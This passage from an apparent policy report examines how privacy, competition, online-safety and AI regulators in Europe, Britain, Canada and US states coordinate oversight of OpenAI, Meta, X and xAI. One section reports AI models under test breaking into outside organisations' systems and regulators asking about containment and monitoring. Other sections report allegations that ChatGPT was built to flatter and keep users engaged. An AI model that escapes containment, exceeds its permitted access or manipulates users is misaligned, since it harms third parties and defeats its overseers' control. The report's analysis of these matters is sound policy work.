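Other authorities can still handle a case that affects only their own residents, and in an emergency they can impose measures for up to three months. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used this emergency power in July 2023 to ban Meta from showing Norwegians advertising based on their behaviour without their consent. That October the Board ordered the Irish authority to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

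### How the Board raised two fines

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for WhatsApp and its parent company, Meta, because both have their EU headquarters in Dublin. In December 2018 the commission began to investigate whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. Two years later it circulated a draft decision proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021).

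Eight authorities, two of them German, objected to the Irish authority's proposed decision on WhatsApp. They disputed the size of the fine and also points of law, such as whether a technical process had made data about non-users anonymous. The Irish authority proposed compromises in April 2021, and Italy withdrew one objection, but no proposal satisfied everyone. In July the Board found further breaches and told the Irish authority to increase the fine. The final fine was €225 million, as the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* records.

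The second dispute was about whether to fine Meta at all. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had found that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States without adequate protection, and it proposed to order the company to stop. All 47 authorities that reviewed the draft accepted both points (they outnumber the countries because German states have their own). Four of them also wanted a fine. The Data Protection Commission (2023) thought a fine would be disproportionate, but the Board required one, and Meta had to pay €1.2 billion.

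| | WhatsApp | Meta's data transfers |
|---|---|---|
| From opening the case to the draft | 24 months | 23 months, including a pause by court order |
| Authorities that objected | 8 | 4 |
| From the draft to the final decision | 8 months | 10 months |
| Fine in the Irish draft | €30–50 million | None |
| Final fine | €225 million | €1.2 billion |

In both cases, the other authorities corrected a lead authority they considered too lenient. Settling the dispute took less than a third of the total time. Four objectors out of 47 were enough to force a vote, but they couldn't impose a fine without persuading most of the Board. No single authority, including the lead, could block the rest.

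These cases were unusually contentious. In 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission settled 163 complaints amicably through the same cooperation procedure and received 1,015 requests for assistance from other European regulators, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

The Board's involvement also gives a company another decision to challenge. WhatsApp sued the Board, and a lower EU court dismissed the case in 2022 because it thought WhatsApp could challenge only the final Irish decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, disagreed in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) and sent the case back. More than seven years after the Irish authority opened its investigation, the lower court had still not ruled on whether the Board was right.

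A bigger weakness is that other authorities can object only after the lead authority has written a draft decision. If it investigates slowly or too narrowly, they have little to review. The Board can order a lead authority to investigate further, but that can take years. The Irish authority challenged one such order, about Meta's handling of sensitive data, in court. It lost in January 2025, more than six years after the original complaint. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) cites this delay as evidence of slow enforcement.

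### New deadlines from 2027

National authorities in the EU had followed different procedural rules on matters such as when to accept a complaint. According to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, these differences hindered the one-stop shop. The EU responded with a law on procedure, Regulation 2025/2518. It came into force on 1 January 2026 but covers only investigations opened and complaints lodged after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*.

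Complaints will have to contain the same basic information everywhere, and an authority that receives a cross-border complaint will have to pass it promptly to the lead authority. Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement* (2026) explains that authorities will be able to close a complaint early if the breach has stopped, though the complainant can object. The lead authority will also have to send the others an early summary of the main issues, so that they can raise disagreements before it spends two years on a draft.

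The European Parliament and national governments agreed on the law in June 2025 and announced a limit of 15 months for an investigation, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The Irish authority would have met the 27-month limit in both the WhatsApp and Meta cases. The new deadlines will therefore help more with complaints that would otherwise wait for years than with large investigations that are already progressing. They also come too late for complaints about how OpenAI launched ChatGPT, because authorities received those in 2023 and 2024.

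### ChatGPT before OpenAI had a lead authority

OpenAI had no office in the EU when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. It therefore had no lead authority, and every national authority could investigate how ChatGPT affected residents of its own country.

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, acted first. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and the company suspended ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI made several changes. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and introduced an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

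Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened their own investigations that spring. In April the Board set up a task force for them to share information about possible enforcement, as Mondaq's *EDPB resolves dispute on Meta transfers and initiates ChatGPT task force* reported. The task force could not decide a case for its members. Its May 2024 report gave only preliminary views and noted that the investigations were still under way.

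By then OpenAI had a lead authority in Ireland. It had registered a Dublin subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the fault, and the Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* pointed out that Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok had already put themselves under Irish supervision in a similar way.

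Several authorities then sent their files to Dublin. The Garante, which had begun formal proceedings three weeks before the recognition, sent only part of its case. It reasoned that Ireland should deal with continuing breaches, while Italy could still punish those that had ended before February 2024. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Among other breaches, it found that OpenAI had started training its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, and had not reported the March 2023 fault to the Garante.

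### Why OpenAI's fine did not survive

In March 2026 Rome's civil court, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision against OpenAI. The court considered only whether Italy still had the power to punish the company, not whether the company had broken the law.

The GDPR has no rule for when a company gains a main establishment in the middle of a case, so the court relied on the Board's 2019 opinion. Under that opinion, pending cases move to the new lead authority, and an authority's power to decide becomes fixed only when it adopts a final decision. The Garante adopted its decision almost nine months after Ireland had become the lead, when it no longer had the power to decide the case.

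The Garante pointed out that the opinion was "mainly" about continuing breaches, but the court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". It also thought that distinguishing continuing breaches from others would cause confusion, because a judge would have to study the details of each breach to find out which authority could investigate it, and one case could be split between two countries. It noted that other authorities had handed over their files. The exceptions for local cases and emergencies did not apply.

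Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish authority can take up the case. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes that it will. Christakis and Monga's *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) doubts that it can. They argue that the Irish authority's power comes from OpenAI's establishment in Dublin, and that some of the conduct had ended before that establishment existed. If they are right, no authority in Europe can now punish that earlier conduct.

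About a dozen European authorities are separately investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment. Under the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could stop every pending case by opening an office in one EU country a month before a fine, even if the new lead authority had no power over DeepSeek's earlier conduct.

Their objection seems strong for a breach that was clearly over, such as the failure to report the fault in March 2023. It is weaker for training, because the Irish authority can examine whatever OpenAI still does with the data. The court also mentions that another authority may act if the lead decides not to handle a case, but a lead can leave a case open for years without formally declining it. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question. When the ruling came out, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal.

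The Cross-Border Data Forum found no other final decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch. After more than three years, the most useful results were the changes OpenAI made in spring 2023 under an emergency order from one authority acting alone.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission can act quickly as lead authority. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with more safeguards. In August 2024 the commission asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using such posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed to stop. In 2025 it opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European data. The commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says it also regulated AI training by other large technology companies based in Ireland, in close cooperation with other authorities. But none of the new inquiries it announced in 2025 was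 into OpenAI.

### Competition cases and the best-placed authority

The European Competition Network links the European Commission and national competition authorities, which all enforce the same EU rules against cartels and the abuse of market power. Since 2004, it has allocated cases to authorities that are well placed to act. An authority is well placed if the conduct has a substantial effect in its country and it can both end the whole breach and gather the evidence. The location of the company's headquarters matters only indirectly, for instance because the documents are there.

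In the European Competition Network, a national authority must tell the European Commission when it starts a formal investigation, and the other members can see this information. If a different authority should handle the case, the members normally try to transfer it within two months. When one authority is dealing with a case, another can suspend its own case or reject a complaint about the same conduct. The authorities can exchange confidential evidence and carry out inspections for one another. The Commission is usually best placed to act when the conduct affects more than three countries.

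National authorities must also show the Commission their planned decision at least 30 days before they adopt it. If the Commission objects, it can open its own proceedings, which removes the national authorities' power to apply EU competition law to that case. It rarely needs to do this, but the possibility gives national authorities a reason to take its comments seriously.

The Commission can also take a case for most of Europe and leave one country out. In 2020 it began investigating whether Amazon favoured its own retail business and sellers who used its delivery service. The Commission excluded Italy, whose national authority already had a similar case. Italy fined Amazon €1.13 billion in 2021. In 2022 the Commission accepted Amazon's promises to change and imposed no fine. Sellers across Europe got some protection, but Amazon faced different outcomes for closely related conduct.

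Something similar happened with AI chatbots. Italy was already investigating how Meta had built its Meta AI chatbot into WhatsApp, a case that Wolters Kluwer's *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access* analyses. In November 2025, Italy widened the case to cover new terms that would shut rival chatbots, including ChatGPT, out of WhatsApp. In December, it ordered Meta to suspend those terms in Italy during the investigation, and the Commission opened its own case for the rest of the European Economic Area.

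Italy could act against Meta within weeks because cases were allocated by their effects and it didn't need permission from Ireland, where Meta has its EU headquarters. If privacy law worked the same way, the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, would have kept its power to fine OpenAI after the company opened an office in Dublin. The Commission could have taken over the Meta case, but responsibility for it would still have been clear.

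### American states can act together or alone

No statute allocates cases among US state attorneys general. When many of them are worried about the same company, a few offices with enough staff and interest volunteer to lead. They sign an agreement to keep shared evidence confidential, demand documents under their own states' laws and negotiate with the company for the group. Smaller offices can join without committing many resources. If the leads reach a settlement, each state decides whether to accept it, and those that do usually file it in their own courts.

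A state can stay out of a joint case or leave it, and sometimes it gets a better result by doing so. In 2022, a group of 40 states led by Oregon and Nebraska settled with Google for $391.5 million over its tracking of users' locations. Texas had sued separately and settled in 2025 for $1.375 billion, more than three times as much, though its claims also covered other privacy issues. Leaving doesn't always help, however. When the federal government settled its competition case against Microsoft in 2001, nine states accepted the terms, while nine others and the District of Columbia kept litigating. The court gave them little more than the settlement had, and Massachusetts, the only one to appeal, lost.

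States have acted against OpenAI both individually and as a coalition. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue the company, over the alleged safety risks of ChatGPT. That month a coalition of 42 attorneys general began investigating it, days after it had filed confidentially to list its shares. New York's attorney general served a subpoena on 12 June, according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. The subpoena demanded documents on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, consumer and health data, its treatment of children and older people, and its models and internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

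On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI under state consumer protection law, as BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reported: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They coordinated the lawsuits but filed each one in a separate state court. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. OpenAI replied that it has protections for younger users that many competitors lack, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

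The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Although OpenAI could change a chatbot for users in one state, it can't easily train a model differently for that state. A court order restricting development would therefore probably affect the company's research everywhere, including in states whose attorneys general never asked for it.

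Eight courts might also order incompatible changes, or some might dismiss claims that others allow. A federal law that overrides state law could stop some of the claims. But separate lawsuits give the states several chances to succeed, and OpenAI can't end them all by winning in one court.

Politics can also affect which attorneys general choose to join a case. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, and that the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023. Most attorneys general are elected, so a popular cause can attract many of them, while a technical problem that voters don't notice may attract none.

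The Meta litigation suggests how long the OpenAI cases could last and how much could be at stake. Most of those 42 attorneys general sued Meta jointly in federal court, and the rest sued in their own states. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that, shortly before the eight states sued OpenAI, Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety.

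### When one authority will not act

| | EU privacy authorities | European Competition Network | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the case | The authority where the company has its main establishment | The best-placed authority, or the Commission | Volunteers lead, and others may join |
| Speed | Weeks for emergency measures, almost three years for the two disputed fines | Weeks for Italy's temporary order against Meta, years for the Amazon cases | Months to a subpoena or lawsuit, often years to a result |
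| Consistency | High, with one decision and a binding vote | Usually high, but the Commission may leave a country out | Common terms for states that settle together, separate results for the rest |
| If one member will not act | Others can mostly take only temporary measures | Another affected authority or the Commission can take the case | Any other state can sue |

The one-stop shop is the most consistent of the three because it produces a single decision for the whole of Europe, which the Board can correct. It also depends most on one authority. If the Irish authority opened no case on how OpenAI trains its models, the Spanish or Polish authority could ask for help, impose a temporary measure or press for action through the Board, but neither could normally finish a case of its own.

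Among American states, by contrast, no single office can stop the others from acting. An attorney general who is reluctant to act therefore does little damage outside one state, and that state's residents may still benefit if OpenAI changes its product nationally. But nobody can settle disagreements between the states either, and OpenAI may have to defend the same product nine times, in Florida and in the eight states that sued in October.

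The competition network handles inaction best, because a case can move to another authority without exposing the company to all of them at once. This works because the authorities apply the same law and the Commission has the power to take over. European and American regulators have no such authority above them, but they can still notify one another early and agree on who is best placed to act, as the network does, provided each keeps the right to act if the chosen regulator does not.

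## Why do gaps remain when many regulators watch one company?

Most of OpenAI's regulators apply different laws from one another, unlike the members of the European Competition Network, so a case that falls outside one regulator's law may not fall under any other's. Legislators have also deliberately exempted some activities. Sometimes a regulator has the power to act but lacks the evidence, because another authority holds it and may not share it.

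### The Grok images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs. xAI, which develops Grok, also offers it as a separate service. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made more than three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including over 23,000 that appeared to show children. By 26 January, authorities in at least eight countries had acted (Jahangir, *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*, 2026).

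Regulators used the powers they had. Malaysia blocked Grok until X added safeguards, and Indonesia made access depend on technical changes and formal registration. India's technology ministry warned X that it could lose legal protections, and X blocked over 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts. In Brazil, the consumer agency, the data protection authority and federal prosecutors jointly gave xAI 30 days to stop Grok from making such images. Australia's online safety regulator asked for more information.

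The regulators that also oversee OpenAI took these steps:

| Date in 2026 | Regulator | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom | Contacts X |
| 7 January | ICO | Confirms that it has asked X and xAI for urgent information |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opens a formal investigation of X |
| 15 January | Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Opens cases against X and xAI |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opens a case against X under the DSA |
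| 3 February | ICO | Opens formal investigations of X and xAI |
| 3 February | Ofcom | Announces that it can't investigate illegal images made by the standalone Grok service |
| 17 February | Irish Data Protection Commission | Opens an inquiry into X's use of personal data |
| 11 June | Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Publishes findings against both companies |
| 14 October | Ofcom | Narrows its investigation to illegal content |

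Two Irish regulators are involved in the case. X's European company is in Dublin, so the Data Protection Commission is its lead privacy regulator under the one-stop shop. Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator, is helping the European Commission with the DSA case, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*.

### What Ofcom could not investigate

In its February update, Ofcom (2026) explained that Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot if it interacts with only one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it usually doesn't cover images the chatbot makes without searching the web, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service.

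Suppose a man in Leeds asks Grok on X to undress a colleague in a photograph, and the picture appears in a public reply. Ofcom can examine whether X had assessed the risk of such pictures and how quickly it removed them. If he makes the same picture with the standalone Grok service and emails it to his friends, Ofcom can't investigate why Grok made it. The standalone service may have to check users' ages if it publishes pornography, but that rule keeps children from seeing the picture and doesn't protect the colleague in it.

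Digital Policy Alert (2026) recorded Ofcom's announcement as a decision that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. Ofcom's position was narrower, since it was still questioning xAI and considering a separate investigation of the company's age checks.

Other laws covered some of what was outside Ofcom's powers. The ICO could investigate xAI directly because data protection law applies to any company that uses people's personal data, whether or not it runs a social network. ICO (2026) lists Grok's development, as well as its deployment, among the things it would examine. Since 6 February, creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent has also been a crime in Britain. But data protection law protects identifiable people, so it gives the ICO little power over a sexual image of a child who doesn't exist. Possessing such an image is also a crime in Britain, but prosecuting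 individual users does not make a chatbot safer.

The British government said in February that it would extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Only Parliament could make that change. Closer cooperation between Ofcom and the ICO would not have given Ofcom any more power over the standalone service.

### Whether Grok is part of X

The Commission faced a similar boundary in the DSA, which puts its heaviest duties on very large platforms. X is such a platform, so the case is against X. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the case concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before adding them. The Commission also widened an older investigation of how X recommends posts.

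X had published three annual risk reports by then. None of them mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a low risk. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that omitting Grok was a breach. She found that Grok comes in three variants and that it is either part of X's service or a "related system" whose risks X had to assess. If she is right, the law already covered Grok, and X created the gap by leaving it out of its reports.

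The same question applies to ordinary chats with ChatGPT. If the Commission decides that Grok is a related system of X, OpenAI will find it harder to leave those chats out of its own risk assessment.

An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that adding new rules is better than enforcing existing ones. Her doubt is reasonable for the EU, where the DSA probably already covered Grok on X, but it doesn't apply to Britain, where the regulator had examined its powers and found them too narrow.

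### Findings without orders

Canada finished its investigation first, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published its legal findings in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). According to a legal summary on Mondaq, xAI launched the image tool in July 2025 but didn't complete an assessment of its effects on privacy until March 2026, two months after the scandal. The companies denied responsibility for what users did with the tool. The commissioner disagreed, because the companies provided the service that collected the personal information and made the images.

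Canada's privacy commissioner recommended that X suspend Grok's image function until it had proper privacy safeguards, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). The companies rejected the findings, saying they had already removed illegal content and limited what users could do. The commissioner could not force them to do more. In its news release, the commissioner's office used the case to call for the power to issue orders and impose fines.

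In this case, the Canadian law covered the conduct and, unlike Ofcom's law, applied to both companies, but it provided no remedy. For the victims, the result may be much the same as if no regulator had been able to investigate.

### How far the regulators coordinated

Cooperation was closest within Britain. Ofcom and the ICO were in regular contact and published their announcements on the same day. Both said they were working with regulators abroad but gave few details. Jahangir asked regulators about their contacts with one another, but none would describe them.

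The obvious place to coordinate was the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, which Coimisiún na Meán chaired at the time. In January it published shared principles for checking users' ages, but the network has no enforcement powers and its members work under different laws. An Ofcom spokesperson told Jahangir that national rules and limits on sharing information affect how far regulators can cooperate. South Korea's regulator had earlier suggested that the network could one day lead joint investigations, if its members were willing and had the legal authority.

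The ICO and the Canadian privacy commissioner opened separate cases against X and xAI, 19 days apart. They might have been able to investigate jointly, because they had completed a joint investigation of 23andMe only seven months earlier. They may have had good reasons not to, since Canada was extending an existing investigation of X, and speed mattered more than it had with 23andMe, whose breach was over. Even so, X and xAI probably had to explain the same safeguards several times.

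Of these regulators, only Canada's was known to have reached a conclusion by early December. The Commission's case was still undecided on 3 December, eleven months after the scandal. It is unclear how far the ICO and the Irish Data Protection Commission have got.

Ofcom's case was also open, and its staff had planned to test X and Grok in February and March using Ofcom's own accounts and devices. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), investigators found that accounts without an age check could sometimes see pornography on X. X fixed the fault, and in October Ofcom set aside the questions about child users without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. The fix was useful, but it had little to do with the images that had prompted the investigation.

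### What the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, around the time of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a model under test at Anthropic, a rival developer, also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI incident, so attention turned to another regulator, the EU's AI Office.

On 24 August, three weeks after its new powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers whose models carry systemic risk extra questions about their safety duties.

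OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and demanded more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' reporting. The German report *KI-Angriffe* (2026) dates the news to 9 October. That day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the AI Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to the makers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, testing by outsiders and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of, Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

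*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission went on to ask how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, as Stanciuc notes, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only the requests for information. A regulator can request information without suspecting a breach, whereas formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine.

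### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes lab incidents as a test of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act exempts a company's research, testing and development before it puts a model on the market or into service. Legislators wanted to let researchers experiment without first meeting rules meant for products.

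Lawyers who doubt the Commission's power rely on that exemption, since both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. A model that breaks into another company's computers has acted outside the laboratory, but an accidental break-in is hard to fit into that definition because nobody intended to run such a trial.

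People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this argument some support because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. They must also protect the model and the computers it runs on. If the exemption covered everything a developer did before release, the reference to development would seem to add little. A defender of the exemption could reply that the duty starts when a model goes on the market and then covers later development, such as updates.

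The facts may also help the Commission. The agent that broke into Hugging Face ran on two OpenAI models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. If OpenAI was already selling either model, it would struggle to call that one unreleased. The Commission could also avoid the question of release by looking at OpenAI's security as a whole, because the staff and systems that failed to contain a model under test may also protect models OpenAI already sells in Europe, which the Act clearly covers. The questions about what each company has changed since the summer suit that approach.

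The exemption looks strong for a model that a developer has never released and that does damage only during a test. It looks much weaker as a defence of poor security across the company. The EU's courts would probably make the final decision, which could take years.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to follow the Commission's information requests with every tool in the Act, from testing models to fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. That capacity would help with the models the Act covers, but it wouldn't bring exempt research under the Act.

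If the exemption does apply, the summer's incidents fell outside the main AI laws in both California and the EU. Prosecutors can still use computer crime laws, and the organisations that the models broke into can sue. But these remedies mostly apply after the damage is done, and they don't give any authority the right to check how a developer contains its next test.

### Evidence that one regulator can't give another

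A regulator with clear power over a company may still miss a problem that another authority has already found. If OpenAI reports a critical incident to California under SB 53, the state can pass the report to its governor and legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but the law doesn't list foreign regulators. The EU's AI Office could ask OpenAI for the same report, but only if it knew the report existed. In the other direction, the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with a foreign regulator only if the two have an arrangement that protects it adequately.

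Several bodies of law limit what regulators can share with each other. Professional secrecy stops officials from disclosing what they learn about a company through their work. In Britain, an ICO official who does so without lawful authority commits a crime, and a similar rule binds Ofcom. Ofcom can share evidence from online safety cases with foreign regulators on a list set by ministers. The 2024 list contained the European Commission and regulators in Australia, France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands. Canada's privacy commissioner was not on it, so Ofcom would have needed another legal basis to share its evidence about Grok with that office.

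Trade secrets get extra protection, and a frontier developer has many, including its source code and training methods. American federal officials can go to prison for disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The protection is useful because companies tell regulators more when they trust that the information won't reach competitors. Sharing a document with a second regulator can also make it less safe, because that regulator may have weaker computer security, or its country's freedom of information law may force it to publish the document.

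Legal privilege keeps a company's confidential discussions with its lawyers out of an investigation, but its scope differs between the US and the EU. In the US it usually covers in-house lawyers, while in EU competition investigations it covers only independent ones. Nobody has yet tested which approach applies under the AI Act. The Commission might therefore be able to obtain a memo by OpenAI's in-house lawyers about a failed safety test that the FTC could not. If the Commission passed the memo to the FTC, OpenAI could go to court to stop the FTC from using it.

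The risk of losing legal privilege can also discourage a company from cooperating with regulators. Most American appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to one authority loses the protection against everyone else, including people suing it. In 2006 Congress let banks give such documents to their supervisors without losing privilege. When it created a new consumer finance regulator in 2010, it forgot to extend the rule to that agency, and it didn't fix the mistake until December 2012. AI developers have no general protection of this kind.

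Classified information is the hardest to share. If American national security agencies classify the results of their model tests, staff at a consumer protection or privacy agency can't read them without a security clearance, and a foreign government that receives them normally can't pass them on without American consent. The agencies can choose whether to write an unclassified summary that describes how severe a weakness is without explaining how to exploit it.

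### What a memorandum of understanding can do

Regulators often sign a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on how they will work together. It usually names contact points and covers how to request information, how to protect what is shared, and when to warn each other about a case. Most memoranda are not legally binding and can't override a secrecy law, so they work only where a statute already permits the regulators to share information.

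Canada's private-sector privacy act lets the commissioner share information with a foreign privacy regulator about conduct that would be similar to a breach of Canadian law. The two must first have a written arrangement, such as a memorandum, that limits how the recipient uses the information and keeps it confidential. In the United States, a 2006 law lets the FTC share evidence with foreign agencies that investigate similar deception or unfairness, if they promise to keep it confidential. Congress made that power temporary and in 2020 extended it until September 2027.

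Where no legal gateway allows regulators to share a company's information, the company can consent to the sharing. Competition authorities reviewing the same merger routinely ask the companies to sign waivers so that the authorities can discuss the evidence, and companies often agree because it speeds up approval. A developer under investigation has less to gain. It might sign if the regulators offered something in return, such as a single set of questions, but it is unlikely to help one regulator prove a breach to another.

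A legal gateway for sharing information doesn't help if officials see no reason to use it. Swift's overseers, for example, saw no reason to tell privacy regulators about the US Treasury's access to payment records. A memorandum between regulators could reduce that risk by listing the kinds of problem they must tell each other about, as written agreements in supervisory colleges do for bad news about a bank.

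### Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Britain has gone further than two-way memoranda. In July 2020 the Competition and Markets Authority, the ICO and Ofcom set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. The four regulators agree on a yearly plan, study new technologies together and publish joint positions where their laws meet. For example, Ofcom and the ICO agreed in 2024 to identify companies that interest them both and to tell each other about their work on them. From April 2024 the Forum also ran a pilot service that gave companies a single informal answer to a question that concerned several of the regulators.

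The Forum has no legal powers. It can't investigate a company, order a member to share evidence or decide which member should take a case. In 2021 its members suggested that the government consider giving them wider legal gateways for sharing information and duties to consult one another.

A House of Lords committee examined the Forum later that year. It welcomed the cooperation but thought voluntary arrangements were not enough, so it recommended legal duties to consult and cooperate. It also wanted the Forum to have the power to direct its members when they disagreed, but the government did not take up that proposal. A regulator that had to follow its colleagues' directions would have been less free to find what they missed.

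There is much less evidence about whether the Forum has changed the outcome of cases. Its own reports mostly describe joint projects, which show that the regulators cooperate but not that they catch more breaches or burden companies less. The Grok case is a useful test, with mixed results so far. The ICO says it works with Ofcom through the Forum, and the two seem to have divided the subject sensibly. Ofcom took the spread of illegal images on X, and the ICO took the use of personal data to make them. But each has to gather evidence from X under its own law, and neither had published a final decision on Grok by the time Canada published its findings.

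### Which gaps need new laws

Regulators can close a gap by themselves when at least one of them has the power to act. If the AI Office and the Irish Data Protection Commission each assume that the other is studying how OpenAI stores distressed users' conversations, a phone call may be enough to fix the problem. Regulators can also agree on who will examine a borderline service, use existing legal gateways for sharing information, and ask a company to waive confidentiality.

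Courts can sometimes impose a duty to cooperate that legislators left out. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority can consider whether a company broke privacy law, but must consult the privacy regulator and can't contradict its decisions. If the privacy regulator doesn't reply within a reasonable time, the competition authority can go ahead, so a slow regulator can't stop a faster one by failing to reply.

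Better cooperation can't give regulators powers that none of them has. Britain needed new legislation to bring the standalone Grok service fully under its online safety rules, and Canada needs new legislation before its federal privacy commissioner can issue binding orders to companies. Legislators would also have to create most of the missing information-sharing gateways, including one between California and the EU, and protect privileged documents that a developer shares with its regulators.

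The research exemption is probably the most serious gap for frontier AI, because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased. Legislators could narrow the exemption while leaving developers free to run tests. They could require developers to report any test in which a model gains access to outside computers without permission, even if no one was hurt. They could also allow the authority that receives the report to send it to regulators in the countries affected, so that the developer no longer decides alone who learns of the incident.

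## What does duplicated oversight cost, and how can it be reduced?

Sending a developer's incident reports to more regulators would close some gaps, but each new recipient may require its own form and deadline and ask its own questions. Companies often complain about this burden, and until recently there was little evidence of its size. The best measurement comes from the United States, where economists compared thousands of companies overseen by different numbers of federal agencies.

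### What overlapping agencies cost companies

*Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) studies what happens to companies when several federal agencies oversee the same subject. It uses the text of the Federal Register from 1994 to 2019. The Register is the government's daily journal, where agencies publish rules, proposed rules, and notices of such things as hearings and enforcement actions. A program sorted the text into 100 topics, including endangered species, health insurance and nuclear materials, by finding words that tend to appear together.

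For each topic and year, they worked out what share of the words each agency had written, then combined the shares into a score:

fragmentation of a topic = 1 − the sum of the squared shares

If one agency writes everything on a topic, the topic's fragmentation score is 0. If the Federal Reserve writes 95% and the SEC 5%, the score is 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²) = 0.095, and if they write half each, it is 0.5. The least fragmented topic, investment companies, averaged 0.34, while freedom of information, which concerns nearly every agency, averaged 0.95.

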